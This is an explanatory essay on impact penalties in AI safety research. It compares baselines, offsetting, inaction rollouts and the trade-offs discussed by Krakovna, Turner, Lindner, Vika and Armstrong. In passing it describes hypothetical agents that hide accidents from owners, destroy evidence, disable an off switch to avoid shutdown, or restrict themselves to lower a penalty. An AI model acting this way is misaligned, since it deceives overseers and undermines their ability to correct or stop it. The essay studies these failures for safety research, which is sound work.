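In the first experiment, Krakovna and colleagues chose λ by looking at the hidden score, which represents what the designer really wants. A designer who could compute that score for a real task could use it as the reward and would not need an impact penalty. Using the score to choose λ favoured the agents, which makes their failures more convincing and their successes less so. An agent that still put the vase back had a strong incentive to do so, but an agent that succeeded might have failed if λ had been chosen without the score.

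They also tuned λ separately for each penalty in each world, so a measure that passed in both the vase world and the box world may have used a different weight in each. The published summary does not show that one weight would work in both. This matters because a real agent would face both problems in the same environment. Choosing λ is hardest when the agent has a vase to rescue and a second object to avoid breaking on the way, and none of these worlds includes that situation.

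In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest penalty weight at which an agent with an exact penalty still earned the full reward for its task, a rule that a designer could follow. On the belt, this rule would select an agent that offsets, because such an agent collects the full reward before it puts the vase back.

The agents also had unusually good information. Krakovna and colleagues gave theirs a perfect model of what a noop would lead to, and most of Turner and colleagues' agents had a perfect model of the whole world. An agent outside a simulation would have to predict what would have happened if it had done nothing, and would sometimes be wrong. It is hard to say whether these mistakes would make offsetting more or less common. An agent would have no reason to break the vase if it wrongly predicted that the vase would have survived anyway. But if it wrongly predicted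 that an object would have broken, it would gain a reason to break something that had never been in danger. Neither experiment tested agents with mistaken models.

Even small worlds can show that the incentive exists. Krakovna and colleagues defend their gridworlds as a proof of concept, in which the behaviour is easy to isolate. A table-based learner needed thousands of attempts at a single layout to discover that putting the vase back increases its reward, but the same reward would favour the same plan for any agent able to find it. A 20-step episode can't show how often a more complex agent would find that plan, or would have an easy way to reverse its task, so this remains to be tested.

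### The missing test

In both belt worlds, an agent that never undoes anything gets the maximum score, which is why the agents with no impact penalty did well. The result for the stepwise baseline therefore shows only that the baseline removes the reason to put the vase back. It doesn't show that an agent using the baseline would undo effects it should undo, for example by closing a door it had opened on the way to its task. A test for that would need a hidden score that drops when the agent leaves the door open.

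Such a test is hard to find. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues comes closest. It uses a door example to argue for the initial inaction baseline, but no agent was trained on that example. The experiments cover the sushi belt, the box, two puzzles in which the agent collects coins, and a world called "Vase", which has a vase on the shortest path to a goal but no belt.

The paper's recommended method caused no side effects or interference in the four worlds where the researchers could compute it exactly. Those worlds could not have revealed either sort of offsetting, because the agent's task is to reach a goal or to collect coins that disappear once it has them, so it has no result to undo. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the method would give an agent a reason to return a rescued vase to the belt, but they report no run of that case.

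Tests in larger environments have not supplied the missing evidence. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) studies agents in SafeLife, a set of grid-based tasks in which patterns of cells grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent has to build patterns in marked places and should leave the existing green ones alone. To measure side effects, the benchmark runs the world for another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes and compares the result with a run of the same total length without the agent.

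That comparison amounts to an initial inaction baseline, so an agent that damaged a green pattern and then restored it could score as well as one that never touched it. But the agents' reward did not include this score or depend on the green cells, so they had no incentive to repair anything. Trained agents had average side-effect scores between 0.23 and 0.32, where 0 means no disturbance, compared with 0.69 for an agent that moved at random. These averages do not distinguish damage the agents avoided from damage they repaired.

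Later work has mostly discussed offsetting without testing for it. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues called offsetting an unsolved problem and asked for a new baseline that would prevent unwanted offsetting and allow the wanted kind. In 2023 Naiff and Goel also argued that agents should undo some temporary effects. Neither review adds an experiment. The stepwise baseline has stayed in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalises each action only once and never penalises inaction, the same two advantages that Turner and colleagues had claimed.

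A later software version of the belt, MASA's *Conveyor Belt*, is available to anyone who wants to repeat the original test. The agent has to stop a vase from reaching the point where it breaks, and by default it has 50 steps instead of 20. The extra steps would give an agent with a recurring penalty more to gain from offsetting. The agent's only four actions are moves, so a researcher who wanted to add an inaction baseline would first have to decide what counts as doing nothing. Because the task is again to protect the vase, the test could detect an agent that undoes too much but not one that undoes too little.

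## When should an agent undo its own actions?

Krakovna and colleagues introduced offsetting in 2018 as an undesirable behaviour. By 2020 they thought some offsetting is desirable, because an agent sometimes has to undo its own actions to prevent damage.

### The door and the red light

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes an agent whose task is to go to the store, which requires opening the front door of the house. If the agent leaves the door open, wind blows in and knocks over a vase. It can prevent this by closing the door behind it, and it still reaches the store. Closing the door is offsetting because it reverses the agent's own earlier action, and it is plainly what the designer would want.

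The second example comes from *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), which Krakovna posted under the name Vika on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. An agent earns a reward for driving a car along a straight road from A to B. After it accelerates, the car keeps a constant speed unless the agent does something. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. If the agent takes the noop, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian. To avoid this, the agent has to brake, which undoes its acceleration, and then accelerate again.

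In both examples, the agent undoes its action before any damage occurs, which prevents a delayed effect of that action. In the conveyor belt example, however, the undoing leads to the damage, because the vase was safe until the agent put it back.

The examples also differ in whether undoing an effect hinders the task. Once the agent is outside, it no longer needs the door open, so closing it doesn't interfere. The car still needs its speed to reach B, so braking delays its arrival.

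### Part of the objective, or only a means to it

Krakovna and colleagues distinguish desirable from undesirable offsetting by whether the effect is part of the task's objective. Undoing an effect is undesirable if it is part of the objective, and desirable if it was only instrumental, meaning that it helped the agent reach the objective but wasn't wanted for itself. Opening the door is instrumental for going to the store, and many of its effects, such as the broken vase, are unrelated to the errand. The objective on the belt is to stop the vase from falling off the end and breaking, so the agent should leave the vase where it put it.

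The criterion applies to effects, and a single action can have some effects that the agent should undo and others that it should leave in place. Opening the door also let the agent out of the house, and closing the door doesn't reverse that effect because the agent is already outside. Likewise, an agent that knocked over a chair on its way to the belt should pick up the chair but leave the vase alone. A rule to reverse whole actions, or to reverse none, would therefore be too crude.

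The criterion also refers to the objective. In the conveyor belt example, the objective includes keeping the vase intact, but the reward does not. Vika calls effects that are part of the objective "task effects". She says that penalising delayed effects conflicts with avoiding unwanted offsetting because task effects are hard to identify.

### Consequences of completing the task

Lindner and colleagues generalise the door example by saying that offsetting is desirable for states that are instrumental to the task, such as the open door, and undesirable for consequences of completing the task, such as the unbroken vase.

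The two versions agree on the door and the belt, but they use different criteria. Krakovna and colleagues ask what the designer wanted, while Lindner and colleagues ask what completing the task caused, which can include many things that nobody wanted.

Arbital's article on low impact contains cases where the two versions disagree. In one, an AI has the task of painting all cars pink and uses paint containing self-replicating nanomachines, which go on multiplying after the last car is pink. The multiplication is a consequence of completing the task in that way, so on Lindner and colleagues' version the AI should leave it alone. The article discusses a rule that exempts all further consequences of a completed task from the impact penalty, and says the rule "seems to allow too much" because it would exempt effects like this one. Krakovna and colleagues' version gives the right answer, because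 the multiplying machines are not part of the objective.

Their version has trouble with a different case. The article mentions that a cure for cancer would reduce hospitals' incomes. This effect isn't part of the objective, so on a literal reading the AI should undo it, which it could do by making people ill in some other way. The designer would want the AI to accept the loss of income as a consequence of the cure.

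| Effect | Is it part of the objective? (Krakovna and colleagues) | Is it a consequence of completion? (Lindner and colleagues) | What the designer would probably want |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front door is open after the agent has left | no, so undo it | no, so undo it | undo it |
| The vase is unbroken after the rescue | yes, so keep it | yes, so keep it | keep it |
| Hospitals earn less after the cure | no, so undo it | yes, so keep it | keep it |
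| Nanomachines in the paint keep multiplying | no, so undo it | yes, so keep it | stop it |

One could rescue the first version by widening "objective" to include every acceptable knock-on effect, but then somebody has to specify which effects are acceptable. Arbital's article tries to avoid this value judgement by suggesting that the AI might accept only the consequences that a typical way of doing the task would have. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice the new colour, and few lead to runaway nanomachines. The article also gives a counterexample, in which an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown would release some.

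Lindner and colleagues warn that states after the task is complete can still have negative side effects. They raise this as an objection to a proposed remedy for offsetting, but it also counts against their own dividing line.

### A rule for tidying up

A similar criterion existed long before impact penalties. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) deals with planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that achieves a stated goal. In one of its examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller, some lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

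They proposed a type of instruction called "restore", to make an agent clean up after itself by closing drawers, hanging up phones and so on. The user names a condition C, such as "the drawer is closed". A plan satisfies the instruction if the following holds:

if C was true when the agent received its command, then at the end either C is true again or the goal requires C to be false

The exception at the end has much the same effect as Krakovna and colleagues' criterion. If C is "the front door is closed" and the goal is to be at the store, the goal doesn't require an open door, so the agent has to close it. If the goal is for the door to be open, the agent leaves it open. The goal must also be true when the plan ends, so the agent can't undo its own result. An agent that receives its whole reward as soon as it completes the task doesn't have this restriction.

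The program plans in two stages. It first finds a way to achieve the goal, ignoring tidiness. Then it goes through the effects of each action and adds a clean-up goal wherever an effect has disturbed a condition on the list. If it can't find a way to achieve a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and tries the next. Cleaning up can also make a mess, as when wiping a countertop drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the program has to check the new actions in the same way.

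Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about the world and that only its actions change anything. This avoids most of the difficulties of choosing a baseline, because the agent must have caused any difference from the starting state. They also relied on a person to list the conditions. An AI following their rule would leave hospital income alone only because nobody would think to list it. A penalty on every difference from the baseline resembles an instruction to restore every fact about the world, without the exception for the goal.

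### Means that are still in use, and means that people like

Some invented cases show where the criterion needs more detail.

Suppose a robot opens the front door to leave for the store. In another house, a robot opens the front door because its owner has asked it to air the hall. Both doors are now open, but only the first robot should close its door, because closing the other would defeat the second robot's task.

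The objective in the second house is fresh air, so the open door is only a means there too, and under a literal reading of the criterion the robot should close it at once. An obvious fix is to have the agent undo a means only when the objective no longer depends on it. The robot should then close the door half an hour later, when the air in the hall is fresh.

The red light example shows that this repair is incomplete. The agent still needs the car's speed as a means to its goal, but it should brake anyway, because a few seconds' delay matters far less than the pedestrian's safety. Whether an agent should undo a means it is still using depends on how much harm that means is about to do.

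An effect can be both a means to the goal and part of it. Suppose a robot has to take the bins to the gate and make the garden path safe to walk on. Clearing the snow from the path lets it reach the gate and also completes half of its task. The criterion handles this case as long as it applies only to effects that are purely instrumental. The clear path is also part of the goal, so it should stay.

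Now suppose the owner asked only for the bins. The clear path is then purely a means, so the criterion implies that shovelling the snow back would be desirable, which nobody would want. Krakovna and colleagues probably didn't intend this, since the instrumental effects in their examples could all do damage. It seems better to read the criterion as identifying which effects an agent may undo. Whether the agent should undo them depends on whether anyone would be better off.

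Lindner and colleagues also point out that impact can be negative, neutral or positive. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns more reward the faster it produces. The impact penalty is based on the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. Some possible waste products, such as oxygen, are harmless, and others are toxic. The AI chooses the reaction that gives high production and little waste, even if most of that waste is poisonous. They add that if the AI found a free way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its other work, it should do so, but the penalty would discourage it. For the same reason, an agent with the initial inaction baseline could gain by putting the snow back, because the path would have been covered in snow if it had done nothing.

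### When undoing does harm

The problem becomes more serious if we extend the earlier bridge example. Suppose a robot builds the bridge only to deliver a parcel across a river. If the robot takes it down on the way home, nobody is worse off. But suppose the robot leaves the bridge standing for some years, and 30 families move to the far bank and use it every day. The bridge is still only a means to the delivery, but removing it would now cut the families off.

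Naiff and Goel warn that the initial inaction baseline can still favour removing it. To see why, suppose the deviation measure checks three facts and adds 1 for each that differs from the baseline, in which the robot never acted.

| Fact | Baseline | Bridge standing | Bridge removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a bridge? | no | yes | no |
| Do people cross the river every day? | no | yes | no |
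| Do families live on the far bank? | no | yes | yes |
| Deviation | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Removing the bridge reduces the deviation from 3 to 1. The families lose their way across, but the measure counts this as an improvement, because nobody crosses the river in the baseline either. In the baseline, no one came to depend on the bridge, so comparing the present with it can't reveal what the families would lose. A measure with a fourth entry for families without access to a town would count some of the harm, but somebody would have to think to add it.

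The age of a change is a rough guide to whether an agent should undo it, since undoing it tends to do more harm as people adapt to the change. Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent plans for a stretch of time and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over that stretch only. An agent that plans its whole trip to the store would have a reason to close the door before the trip ends, but no reason to demolish a bridge built years ago. They think this may be better than either extreme, though it would overlook delayed effects that appear after the stretch ends. Age is also an imperfect sign of whether people depend on something. A traveller might cross a bridge in its first hour and need it to get home. A ladder that has leaned against a wall for ten years may be of no use to anyone.

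Even when undoing is clearly right, people disagree about how thorough it should be. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) studies how an AI agent that works on a computer should recover from harm it has caused. In one example, the agent installs what looks like a routine software update, and the update makes the computer part of a network that attacks other machines. The agent could disconnect the computer and stop the malicious process, which is quick, or it could restore a backup. It could also wipe the disk and reinstall everything, which removes more of the damage but could destroy work the owner wants to keep.

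Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans and had people rate each plan on eight qualities, including whether it avoided creating new harms. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were somewhat less thorough. But agreement between people who judged the same pair was low, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The participants also read written plans and didn't live with the results, so this is limited evidence about what owners would want. Still, it suggests that restoring everything is a poor default, even for effects that nobody wanted.

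These cases suggest that an agent should undo an effect outside the objective when

harm from leaving it > harm from undoing it + cost of undoing it

By contrast, the earlier inequality for when undoing pays counts harm to other people only if the deviation measure happens to record it.

### Restoring the world and hiding what happened

Lindner and colleagues describe offsetting as the case where an agent "covers up its tracks". This phrase conflates repairing damage with hiding it. An agent that mends a vase it broke partly restores the world, whereas an agent that sweeps the pieces under a carpet changes only what the owner knows. An agent can also repair damage openly, by mending the vase and telling the owner.

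A penalty on differences may favour both. If the deviation measure includes people's beliefs, the agent can reduce the penalty by hiding the accident from the owner, much as Arbital's AI could by stopping people from noticing their pink cars.

Both versions of the criterion would also allow the agent to erase the owner's knowledge of the accident, because that knowledge isn't part of the objective or a consequence of completing the task. Most owners would object. The criterion needs a separate exception for what people know about the agent's conduct, because they rely on that knowledge to correct the agent.

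Armstrong and Levinstein considered defining low impact as leaving no detectable trace. They give the example of a person in nineteenth-century London. If nobody today can tell from all the available evidence whether this person existed, the person probably had very little impact. To make the idea precise, they imagine an ideal reasoner with access to everything in a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on. If the reasoner can't tell whether the AI was ever on, the AI had no impact. If it can, then the more data it needs before one answer fits the evidence ten times as well as the other, the smaller the impact.

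An agent could not satisfy this definition just by fooling its owner, because the ideal reasoner would also examine the pieces under the carpet. But the agent would still have a reason to destroy evidence. The definition also does not cover what happens in the fifty years before the reasoner looks. The forgotten Londoner may have had a miserable life, and an AI could likewise make someone miserable without any trace remaining at the time of the test.

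Undoing a change doesn't erase what happened while it was in place. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), a paper on AI agents that improve themselves, gives an example. Undoing a change to an agent's standing instructions is easy if someone has kept a copy of the old ones, but it doesn't take back the answers the agent gave users in the meantime. So even an agent that restores the earlier state perfectly may still need to tell people what happened, and perhaps apologise.

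### What the penalty does not contain

The two open doors show why a penalty on differences can't apply the criterion. In both houses, the door is open but would be closed if the robot had done nothing. If the houses are otherwise identical, they have the same present state sₜ and the same baseline bₜ. The deviation d(sₜ, bₜ) is then the same in both, whatever function the designer chooses for d, and multiplying it by λ can't separate the two cases. Yet one robot should close the door now and the other should wait. They opened the door for different purposes, and the deviation measure doesn't receive that information. The task reward might supply some of it, since the two robots have different tasks.

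Another missing consideration is how much the effect matters. In the comments on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the red light example shows that an impact measure must take some account of what things mean. He contrasted a pedestrian going from alive to dead, which is bad, with a pigeon going from the road into the air, which is fine. Vika replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure would penalise the death more because hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than making a pigeon fly.

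The reply works for that pair, but it's less convincing for closer comparisons. Another commenter, Koen Holtman, asked about a choice between running over one person, several pigeons or several cats, where a count of lost options might not match people's views. Vika agreed that impact measures probably need some knowledge of those views, though she thought agents might learn it by observing the world. Alex Turner, who devised the attainable utility measure, added that some harms, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, are too far from the agent to affect its options.

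In the bridge case, the agent would also have to know who uses the bridge now and what they would do without it. Weld and Etzioni faced the same difficulty when they considered letting an agent clean up after others. They wrote that an agent that didn't know people's goals might tidy away something that someone wanted, or start tidying while the person was still at work.

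## Does comparing each action with doing nothing solve the problem?

An agent would not need to know who depends on the bridge it built if it had no reason to take the bridge down. The stepwise inaction baseline removes that reason because its reference state reflects everything the agent did before its last action, including building the bridge.

### The case for the stepwise baseline

Turner and colleagues designed this baseline so that an action incurs its penalty once, when the agent takes it. If the agent's last action was a noop, replacing it with a noop changes nothing, so the deviation and the penalty are both zero.

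The earlier belt example, with a reward of 50 and λ at 1, shows why an agent would then leave the rescued vase alone. Suppose the deviation is 1 whenever the agent's last action changed whether the vase will survive, and 0 otherwise. Taking the vase off the belt saves it, so the agent receives a penalty of 1. Standing still afterwards adds no penalty, however many steps remain. Putting the vase back would add another penalty of 1, because the vase would then break.

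| Plan | Total with the initial inaction baseline | Total with the stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Take the vase off and keep it safe | 32 | 49 |
| Take the vase off and put it back | 44 | 48 |

The agent can't recover the penalty for the rescue by reversing the rescue. A truncated penalty, which ignores gains, gives the same ranking, with totals of 50 and 49, because it penalises only putting the vase back. This agrees with the belt experiments, where every agent with a stepwise baseline kept the vase safe.

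Turner and colleagues also wanted the reference state to include how other people respond to the agent. In the example of the families across the river, demolishing the bridge reduced the deviation from the initial inaction baseline from 3 to 1 on the three-fact measure used earlier. With the stepwise baseline, the reference is a world in which the bridge stands and people cross it every day. Leaving the bridge alone therefore incurs no penalty, while demolishing it changes two of the three facts and incurs a penalty of 2.

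Damage becomes part of the reference state in the same way. If a robot broke a window yesterday, today's baseline contains a broken window, and the robot gains nothing by mending it. An absolute penalty, which counts gains as well as losses, would even apply to the repair.

### Effects that arrive late

The simplest stepwise comparison covers only one step, so it misses the many consequences that take longer. Vika gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is falling but still whole, and it is also whole in the baseline. By the time it hits the ground, the agent has taken another action. Skipping that later action would not have saved the vase, so the vase is broken in the baseline too, and the agent is never penalised for breaking it.

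Inaction rollouts repair this by comparing two predicted futures instead of two present states. After each action, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts from the present state and predicts what follows if the agent does nothing more.
2. It starts from the stepwise baseline state and makes the same prediction.
3. It compares the two predictions and attributes the difference to the agent's last action.

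If the vase lands two steps after the state in which it is first in the air, the predictions look like this:

| Further noops | Prediction from the present state | Prediction from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | vase in the air | vase on the balcony |
| 1 | vase in the air | vase on the balcony |
| 2 | vase broken | vase on the balcony |
| 3 and later | vase broken | vase on the balcony |

In their 2019 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compare the whole of both futures. Let V be anything the deviation measure values, such as the ability to reach some state. They define the rollout value of a state s as

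RV(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₖ γᵏ × V(the state reached from s after k noops)

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty then uses the difference between RV(bₜ) and RV(sₜ) instead of the difference between V(bₜ) and V(sₜ).

For the falling vase, let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and let γ be 0.9. The baseline has a rollout value of 1. In the prediction from the present state, the vase is whole only in the first two rows, so the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The penalty for letting go of the vase is therefore 0.81 × λ, and the agent receives it immediately, while the vase is still falling.

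Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at only one later moment, the ninth time step in their experiments. This is simpler to compute, but it misses anything that happens afterwards. The sum over all steps has no cut-off, but it gives distant effects very little weight. With γ at 0.9, a vase that would break after 50 noops adds only about 0.005 to the sum.

Measures based on what the agent could still do don't always need this help. If nobody can catch the falling vase, a state with the vase back on the balcony is already unreachable, and relative reachability registers the loss immediately. It needs the help when the agent could still catch the vase, because that state is then still reachable.

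Turner and colleagues describe such a case. People will shut an agent down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, comparing single actions gives a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable the switch at the second step. If the comparison were with actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the γ of 0.996 in their experiments. Rollouts restore the comparison with shutdown, because in them the agent that waited does nothing at the second step either. They say their Model-free agent failed the off-switch test because it had no rollouts.

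### The front door in numbers

Rollouts ensure that the agent is penalised for a delayed effect, but they also fix when it is penalised. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) show why this matters with their example in which an agent leaves for the store and wind from the open front door breaks a vase.

The paper describes the states without giving values, so these numbers are invented. The agent earns 10 for reaching the store, λ is 1, and γ in the rollouts is 0.9. V is 1 if the agent could still end up with an intact vase and 0 if it couldn't. Both plans take three actions. The agent opens the door, then either does nothing or closes it, and then walks to the store. The walk adds no penalty of its own.

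When the agent opens the door, the vase is still whole and the agent could still save it, so V is 1. After one noop the vase is broken and V is 0. The rollout value is therefore 0.1. If the agent had stayed at home with the door shut, the rollout value would be 1, so the penalty for opening the door is 0.9.

If the agent now does nothing, the vase breaks. But the agent's last action was a noop, so the present state matches the baseline and the penalty is 0.

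If the agent closes the door instead, the vase will survive and the rollout value is 1. In the baseline, the agent does nothing, the door stays open and the vase is broken, so the value is 0. Closing the door therefore raises the value by 1. The penalty for this increase is 0 if it is truncated and 1 if it is absolute.

| Baseline and penalty | Plan | Opening the door | Second action | Walking to the store | Reward minus penalties |
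|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, truncated | leave the door open | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Stepwise, truncated | close the door | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Stepwise, absolute | leave the door open | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Stepwise, absolute | close the door | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Initial inaction, either | leave the door open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Initial inaction, either | close the door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

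With the truncated penalty, the agent is indifferent, so any small inconvenience, such as an extra step, is enough to make it leave the door open. With the absolute penalty, the agent does better to let the vase break, so it has an incentive not to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues say that the stepwise comparison gives the agent no incentive to close the door, which understates the problem for the absolute penalty.

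Even this indifference holds only if the measure ignores time. Suppose the measure also values the ability to reach a state with a broken vase, discounted by 0.9 for each step needed. In the baseline the vase is already broken, so the value is 1. After closing the door, the agent would need two steps, one to open it again and one for the wind to break the vase, so the value is 0.81. A truncated penalty counts the difference of 0.19 as a loss, so closing the door becomes the worse plan here as well.

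Changing λ doesn't help. With the absolute penalty, leaving the door open beats closing it at every positive λ, and once λ passes about 11, the agent stays at home.

In the door example, the initial inaction baseline gives the right result. The vase is whole in the world where the agent never left, so a broken vase adds a penalty of 1 at every remaining step, and the agent can avoid this by closing the door. The baseline needs no rollout here because the vase breaks before the episode ends. If the episode ended before the wind reached the vase, this baseline too would fail to penalise the damage, unless the designer added a rollout from the final state.

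An agent with the stepwise baseline has one reason to protect the vase, but only before it opens the door. If it could first fit a spring that pulls the door shut, the vase would stay intact in the rollout after opening, and opening the door would incur no penalty. The penalty encourages the agent to arrange things so that it can safely stop at any moment, and is not reduced by an intention to tidy up later.

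Lindner and colleagues object to this feature of rollouts because it lets an agent decide to jump but not plan its landing. They suggest predicting the future from the present state by assuming the agent follows its own policy instead of doing nothing. In the door example, an agent whose policy is to close the door would then incur no penalty for opening it. With a truncated penalty, closing the door would incur no total penalty and leaving it open would incur a penalty of 0.9, which is the result the designer wants. With an absolute penalty, closing it would still incur a penalty of 1.

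The suggestion makes prediction harder. An inaction rollout requires only a model of what a noop leads to in each state, as Vika notes, whereas predicting the results of a policy requires a model of the whole environment. The penalty for opening the door would also keep changing during training, because it would depend on what the agent's current policy would do next.

### The trade-off

In July 2020 Vika described these results as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty for an action is final, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back on the belt or by closing the door. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent can reduce its penalty by undoing what it did, whether or not the designer wanted the effect to last.

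Her red light example has the same structure as the door example. The agent incurs a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, driving through the light is the default and incurs no penalty, while stopping would probably incur a further one. The initial inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a state in which the car never left its starting point and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to brake.

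The starting-state baseline gives the right result in both the belt and door examples. Both vases were whole at the start, so the agent keeps the first off the belt and shuts the door to protect the second. But, as Vika notes, this baseline also gives the agent an incentive to interfere. If a child in the house was going to knock the vase over anyway, the agent would have a reason to lock the child out of the room. As we saw with the factory robot, this baseline also works only when the task is to preserve something.

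| Baseline, with an absolute penalty | Rescued vase | Front door | Child about to break a vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | keeps it safe | closes it | interferes |
| Initial inaction | puts it back on the belt | closes it | leaves the child alone |
| Stepwise inaction | keeps it safe | leaves it open | leaves the child alone |

Krakovna and colleagues chose the initial inaction baseline for their 2020 method, a year after recommending the stepwise one. They judged it more important to avoid delayed side effects reliably, and depended on the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting.

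The initial inaction baseline is harder to use with standard reinforcement learning methods. These methods rely on rewards that, like the stepwise baseline, depend only on the previous state. To compute the initial inaction baseline, the algorithm also has to know how many steps have passed since the episode began. Vika proposes drawing one state at random from a predicted idle episode and using it as the baseline throughout. She also proposes imposing a single penalty at the start, based on comparing the agent's planned course with doing nothing. When a reader asked how a penalty on a whole policy would make learning simpler, she replied that the algorithm could pick a random number of steps, run both courses for that long and compare where they end. This again requires a model of the whole environment.

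### Agents that restrict themselves

In the comments on the same post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. He meant that an agent would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. People do this when they expect to be tempted, but an agent that maximises a fixed reward should have no need to.

A simplified version of his example shows where the incentive comes from. A robot has to walk to a blue button. Its one auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button, and the value of that goal is 0.9ᵏ when the robot is k steps away. The robot's eight-step walk starts 7 steps from the red button, comes as close as 3 steps, and ends 7 steps away again. The value of the auxiliary goal rises from 0.48 to 0.73 as the robot approaches the red button, then falls back to 0.48 as it moves away. With an absolute penalty and λ = 1, the penalty is about 0.25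 in each direction, or 0.50 in total.

Suppose that before setting out, the robot can lock itself out of the red button until the fifteenth turn. This lowers the value of the auxiliary goal to 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, and incurs a penalty of 0.27. The walk then incurs no penalty, because from any point on its route the robot could reach the red button on the fifteenth turn and no sooner, whether it takes a step or stands still. The robot has accepted a penalty of 0.27 to avoid one of 0.50. The lock doesn't interfere with the robot's planned route, which never included the red button.

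Armstrong found the same problem with the initial inaction and starting-state baselines. In those reference states the robot stays 7 steps from the red button. The penalty at each step is the gap between 0.9⁷ and the current value of the auxiliary goal, and these gaps add up to about 0.94 over the walk. A restriction that always kept the red button exactly seven turns away would reduce the total to zero.

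In a follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, he concluded that the inconsistency comes from the deviation measure, not from the way the stepwise baseline resets at every step. Attainable utility depends on how well the agent could do if it acted optimally, so removing some of its available actions changes the result. A penalty that depended only on features of the states, such as the number of broken vases, would be an ordinary reward function even with a stepwise baseline, and the agent would gain nothing by restricting its own actions.

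He added that this conclusion depends partly on how the designer describes the locked robot. The designer can say that it has fewer actions, or equally that it is in a different state, where walking south has the same result as standing still. Under the second description, the agent is consistent over time by definition, but it still has the same reason to get into that state.

One reader doubted that an agent would have a way to restrict itself that the designer's model of the environment left out. The reader also pointed out that the trick depends on what calculates the penalty. If a separate system calculates it as though the agent still had all its actions, the agent doesn't lower its penalty by restricting itself. But if that system accounts for the agent's commitments, the agent could commit itself to the course of action with the lowest penalty, and the system would stop counting the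 alternatives.

The problem affects all three baselines, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them, but it makes a better baseline less likely to be enough. Turner and colleagues use auxiliary goals to keep an agent able to do other jobs that people may want from it. An agent can lower its penalty by making itself unable to do those jobs, which defeats that purpose.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

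Lindner and colleagues argue that the baseline should represent a safe course of action, and that doing nothing often isn't one. A cleaning robot can usually stop without harm, but if an agent driving on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, because at every step it compares the agent's action with letting go of the wheel of a moving car. The initial inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver, since the car is already moving in the starting state.

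Rollouts make such a comparison almost uninformative. If the road is so winding that the car crashes after two noops, whatever the agent did just before, both predictions end in a crash and only their first two states can differ. With γ at 0.9, those two states carry 19% of the weight, so an agent that spills coffee in the car incurs at most about a fifth of the usual penalty. In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues suggested "following the road" as a better default for a car, but they acknowledged that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task.

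In other environments, comparing each action with doing nothing penalises too much. Lindner and colleagues consider worlds in which small causes have large effects, as in the weather. If an agent walks across a yard, the weather some weeks later may be different than if it had stayed still. Every action therefore incurs a large penalty, and the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers λ until the agent acts, the penalty may be too weak to prevent serious harm, because it does not distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather. The problem is worse for more capable agents, which foresee more of these differences.

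They suggest comparing probabilities instead of single futures. If a storm is equally likely whether or not the agent walks across the yard, the deviation is zero, even though the actual weather would differ. They knew of no method that had put this into practice.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a drawback of averaging over possible futures with a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not get in the person's way on those occasions, and it should not break the vase itself on the others, but an average can't distinguish between them. Krakovna and colleagues would instead compare the agent's effects with the future that was actually going to happen, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

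### What happens by default, or what ought to happen?

Lindner and colleagues want a safe baseline, while Krakovna and colleagues want one that shows what happens by default. Adam Shimi raised the same issue in a comment on Vika's post. He suggested that the trade-off arises because the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what should not, such as running over a pedestrian. An impact measure could assign the baseline a value, so that the agent would preserve a good baseline and depart from a bad one.

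Vika replied that stating what should happen would usually require people to supply information about each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. Shimi answered that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing someone by doing nothing. Vika thought this intuition came partly from the word "killing". She argued that doing nothing is like never having been deployed, and that a death that occurs while an agent is not deployed is not part of the agent's impact.

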